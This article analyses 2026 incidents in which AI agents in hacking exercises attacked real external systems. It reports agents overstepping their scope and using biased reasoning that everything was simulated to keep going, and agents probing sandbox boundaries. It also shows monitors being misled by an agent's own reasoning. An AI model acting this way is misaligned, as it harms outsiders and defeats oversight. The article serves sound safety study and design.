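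Irregular normally checks that a fictional company does not share a name with a real one, but the check missed this website because it was little known. The attack on the website also resulted from a combination of conditions. The names matched, the network was open, and the agent had been told in its prompt that the network was closed. A shared name does no harm on a closed network, and an agent that knows it is online may be more careful.

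Ordinary test results gave little warning of the incidents, which occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If every run carried the same risk, a batch of 1,000 would have only a 4% chance of including one. Irregular says the incidents usually began late, often after hundreds of steps. They were also hard to detect with its monitoring tools, because an agent in a hacking exercise behaves suspiciously all the time.

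An engineer could have tested the assumption much more easily by trying to reach an outside address from the test machine before each run. A HAZOP team would arrive at the same check by applying the guide word "more" to the agent's network access.

Irregular now plans to recheck names before each run, since people register new ones constantly. This could prevent another attack on a company that shares the target's name, but it would not have prevented the registry incident, in which the agent used a name nobody had taken. A closed network would have prevented both incidents.

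### What the models did when the target looked real

| Model | Signs that the target was real | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It hardly considered that it might be attacking outsiders | Tried to abandon the task, could not, and entered outside systems |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It recognised in all four runs that the company was real | Continued, assuming the company was part of the exercise |
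| Claude Mythos 5 | It noted that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that the internet was simulated | Continued |
| Anthropic's internal research model | It first concluded that it was on a copy of the internet, then realised that the target was real | Stopped |
| Gemini | It realised that the companies were real | Stopped in all three incidents, according to Google |

In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which arguably had good reason to believe the prompt. In September it withdrew much of this assessment, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now found "biased reasoning", meaning the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

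The best evidence for this comes from Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident, without the preceding text, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results real. During the incident, the model had clearly identified signs of the real internet in only about 1% of its steps.

Anthropic also replayed parts of the incidents, restarting a model from a chosen point in the record to see what else it might have done. The internal research model had stopped on its own in the actual run, which Anthropic saw as encouraging in July. When researchers replayed it from the same point, it stopped only about 5% of the time.

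This is also a reason for caution about Gemini. The Brussels Times reports that Google does not regard the incidents as misalignment, and that Gemini ended all three attempts itself. That is encouraging, but a model that ended only 37% of such attempts would still end all three about 5% of the time.

### What a human tester would be expected to do

Professional security testers normally agree with the client on a written scope that lists the systems they may attack and a contact in case of problems. A tester who finds a machine not on the list is expected to leave it alone and ask, even if it has the right name. Attacking it without permission could be a crime.

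Anthropic's prompts did not say which systems were in scope, so the agents did not break an explicit rule. But Irregular says its instructions gave the internal addresses where the agent should find the target. A human tester would therefore have had good reason to question a target found anywhere else. Anthropic also thinks a person would probably have realised the registry was real, given how much work it took to publish there. At one point, Mythos 5 was looking for money to pay for a phone number so it could open an email account.

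Human testers can also stop and call someone. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task when it could no longer reach the target, and tried seven more times later in the run, but it had no working fallback. A tool that ended the run and alerted a person would have been simple to provide.

Anthropic's experiments have cast some doubt on its earlier suggestion, made in July, that a clear statement of scope in the prompt would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Researchers replayed Mythos 5 from points near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder to deal only with the systems named in the task. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since the reminder.

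Stating a rule at the start might work better than adding it after the model has committed to a plan. But these runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, and Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions. A network that blocks everything outside the scope works equally well throughout a run.

### Emulated tools

Engineers can avoid the danger of connecting an agent to live systems by giving it simulated tools. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) introduced an early system of this kind, ToolEmu, in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*. When the agent asks to transfer money, for example, a second language model, the emulator, writes the reply that a bank's software might give, so engineers don't have to program a simulated bank. Another model then checks the record for risky actions by the agent. The emulator can also include details that make a mistake more likely, such as two customers with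 similar names.

ToolEmu's 144 test cases use 36 sets of tools. Many of the instructions leave out something important, so a careful agent would need to check before acting. Even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases, according to the automatic judge. Human reviewers found that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified would also be failures in the real world. If that proportion held for the safest agent, its real failure rate would be about 16%, plus any failures the judge missed. The agents used 2023 models, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest, but later tools work in much the same way.

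### Automated auditors

ToolEmu uses test cases written in advance. In newer tools, an agent called the *auditor* develops each scenario during the test. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is one of the best-known examples. A researcher writes a short "seed" instruction, such as "find out whether the model deletes files when its instructions conflict". The auditor then invents a workplace, plays the user and supplies the results of the model's tool calls. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. A judge model scores the conversation.

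Petri's first published trial tested 14 models with 111 seeds and found behaviours including deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make it harder for models to recognise a test. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 and has transferred the tool to a non-profit organisation.

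Making audits realistic is a persistent problem. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, compared Petri's audits with records of real use. Their "realism win rate" is presumably the share of comparisons in which the audit looks more genuine, so 50% would mean the two were indistinguishable. The rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when the auditor had instructions, tool descriptions and code from real products. The models cheated on their tasks about as often as before, which suggests that the lack of realism had not badly distorted earlier estimates of this behaviour. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Petri 3.0 Adds Realism, Adaptability to AI Model Evaluations* reports that Petri 3.0 has an add-on that applies the same idea by using a model's actual instructions and surrounding software.

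Testers usually worry that a model will behave better if it realises it is being tested. In the 2026 incidents, Mythos 5 used the idea that it was in a simulation to justify actions it had described as wrong if done in the real world. An audit needs to look for both problems.

Anthropic's audits before release had not found misbehaviour this serious. They had never included a hacking exercise that showed signs of both simulation and reality and had no solution within its scope. An auditor can produce many variations on a seed, but someone must first write a seed about the right subject. A hazard list, whether from experts or a language model, could supply more seeds.

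### Replaying the incidents in a simulation

After the incidents, Anthropic added three scenarios to its standard tests, based on those incidents and similar cases. In the first, the agent could solve a hacking exercise only by going outside the permitted systems. In the second, it could not finish an ordinary computing task without probing or crossing the boundary of its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain it. The third was a simplified version of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The figures show how often each model took a severely harmful action, tried to cross the boundary or attacked the simulated Hugging Face.

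| Model | Impossible hacking exercise | Sandbox boundary | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic's two newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5, as the company emphasises, but in the hacking exercise they did somewhat worse than the older Opus 4.7. They clearly improved on both older models only in the sandbox results.

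The percentages for the hacking exercise are probably too high, because the auditor was trying to provoke harmful behaviour. A more basic limitation is that the test cannot show how often the same model would mistake something on the real internet for a fake. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake.

Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may tend to assume they are in one when they are unsure. Training in simulation could therefore leave an agent less prepared for a real system, because the agent may mistake it for a test.

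Anthropic had considered training that might have helped. It had early versions of exercises in which the task was impossible and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these exercises and another without, and released the one trained without them, partly because employees found it more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake. The company had a partial remedy and decided against it on weak evidence, so it had not simply overlooked the need for a model to accept failure.

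### Can a general model improvise?

Software agents can now try things their designers didn't plan, unlike the machines described in the Fitts report. When one route to an email account failed, Mythos 5 took hundreds of unscripted steps trying others. If improvising just means finding another way to reach a goal, general models can already do it, though sometimes far too persistently.

The models were much less reliable at noticing that the usual rules no longer applied, as a driver must at a dark traffic light. In one experiment, researchers replayed Mythos 5 from just before it committed to publishing the harmful software and added stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without that evidence. It abandoned the plan to use the real registry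 only when told outright in a message that the system was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

Newer models can also behave inconsistently across unfamiliar situations. Anthropic restarted Opus 5 at decision points in three of the incidents. Opus 5 held back every time in the Mythos 5 incident, about half the time in the Opus 4.7 incident and almost never in the research model's incident. Mythos 5.1 was more consistent and held back in roughly 75% to 85% of replays of each incident. These tests covered only one turn and made each model continue another model's work, so they are only a rough guide to how a model would act if it had done the task from the start.

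The evidence is also narrow. Most of it comes from one company's models in exercises that told them to attack something, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, is investigating the incidents separately from its November report on Anthropic's research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The published experiments have no human comparison group. People can also stick to a plan despite new evidence against it, and some human testers might have attacked the wrong website if a trusted employer had assured them it was fake.

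Designers could have a separate model check an agent's actions and their results without reading the agent's explanations. The gap between 79% and 1% in the Mythos 5 experiment suggests that this would be a practical safeguard, because the model could often recognise a real system when it saw the evidence without its own earlier reasoning. Anthropic found a similar effect when it tested one of its monitoring systems on the incident. The monitor flagged about half of the actions when the agent's written reasoning was left out, but only about 1% when it was included, apparently because the monitor accepted the claim that everything was simulated. Designers would first need to measure how often such a checker raises false alarms in genuine simulations, because operators would soon switch off a checker that stopped every exercise.
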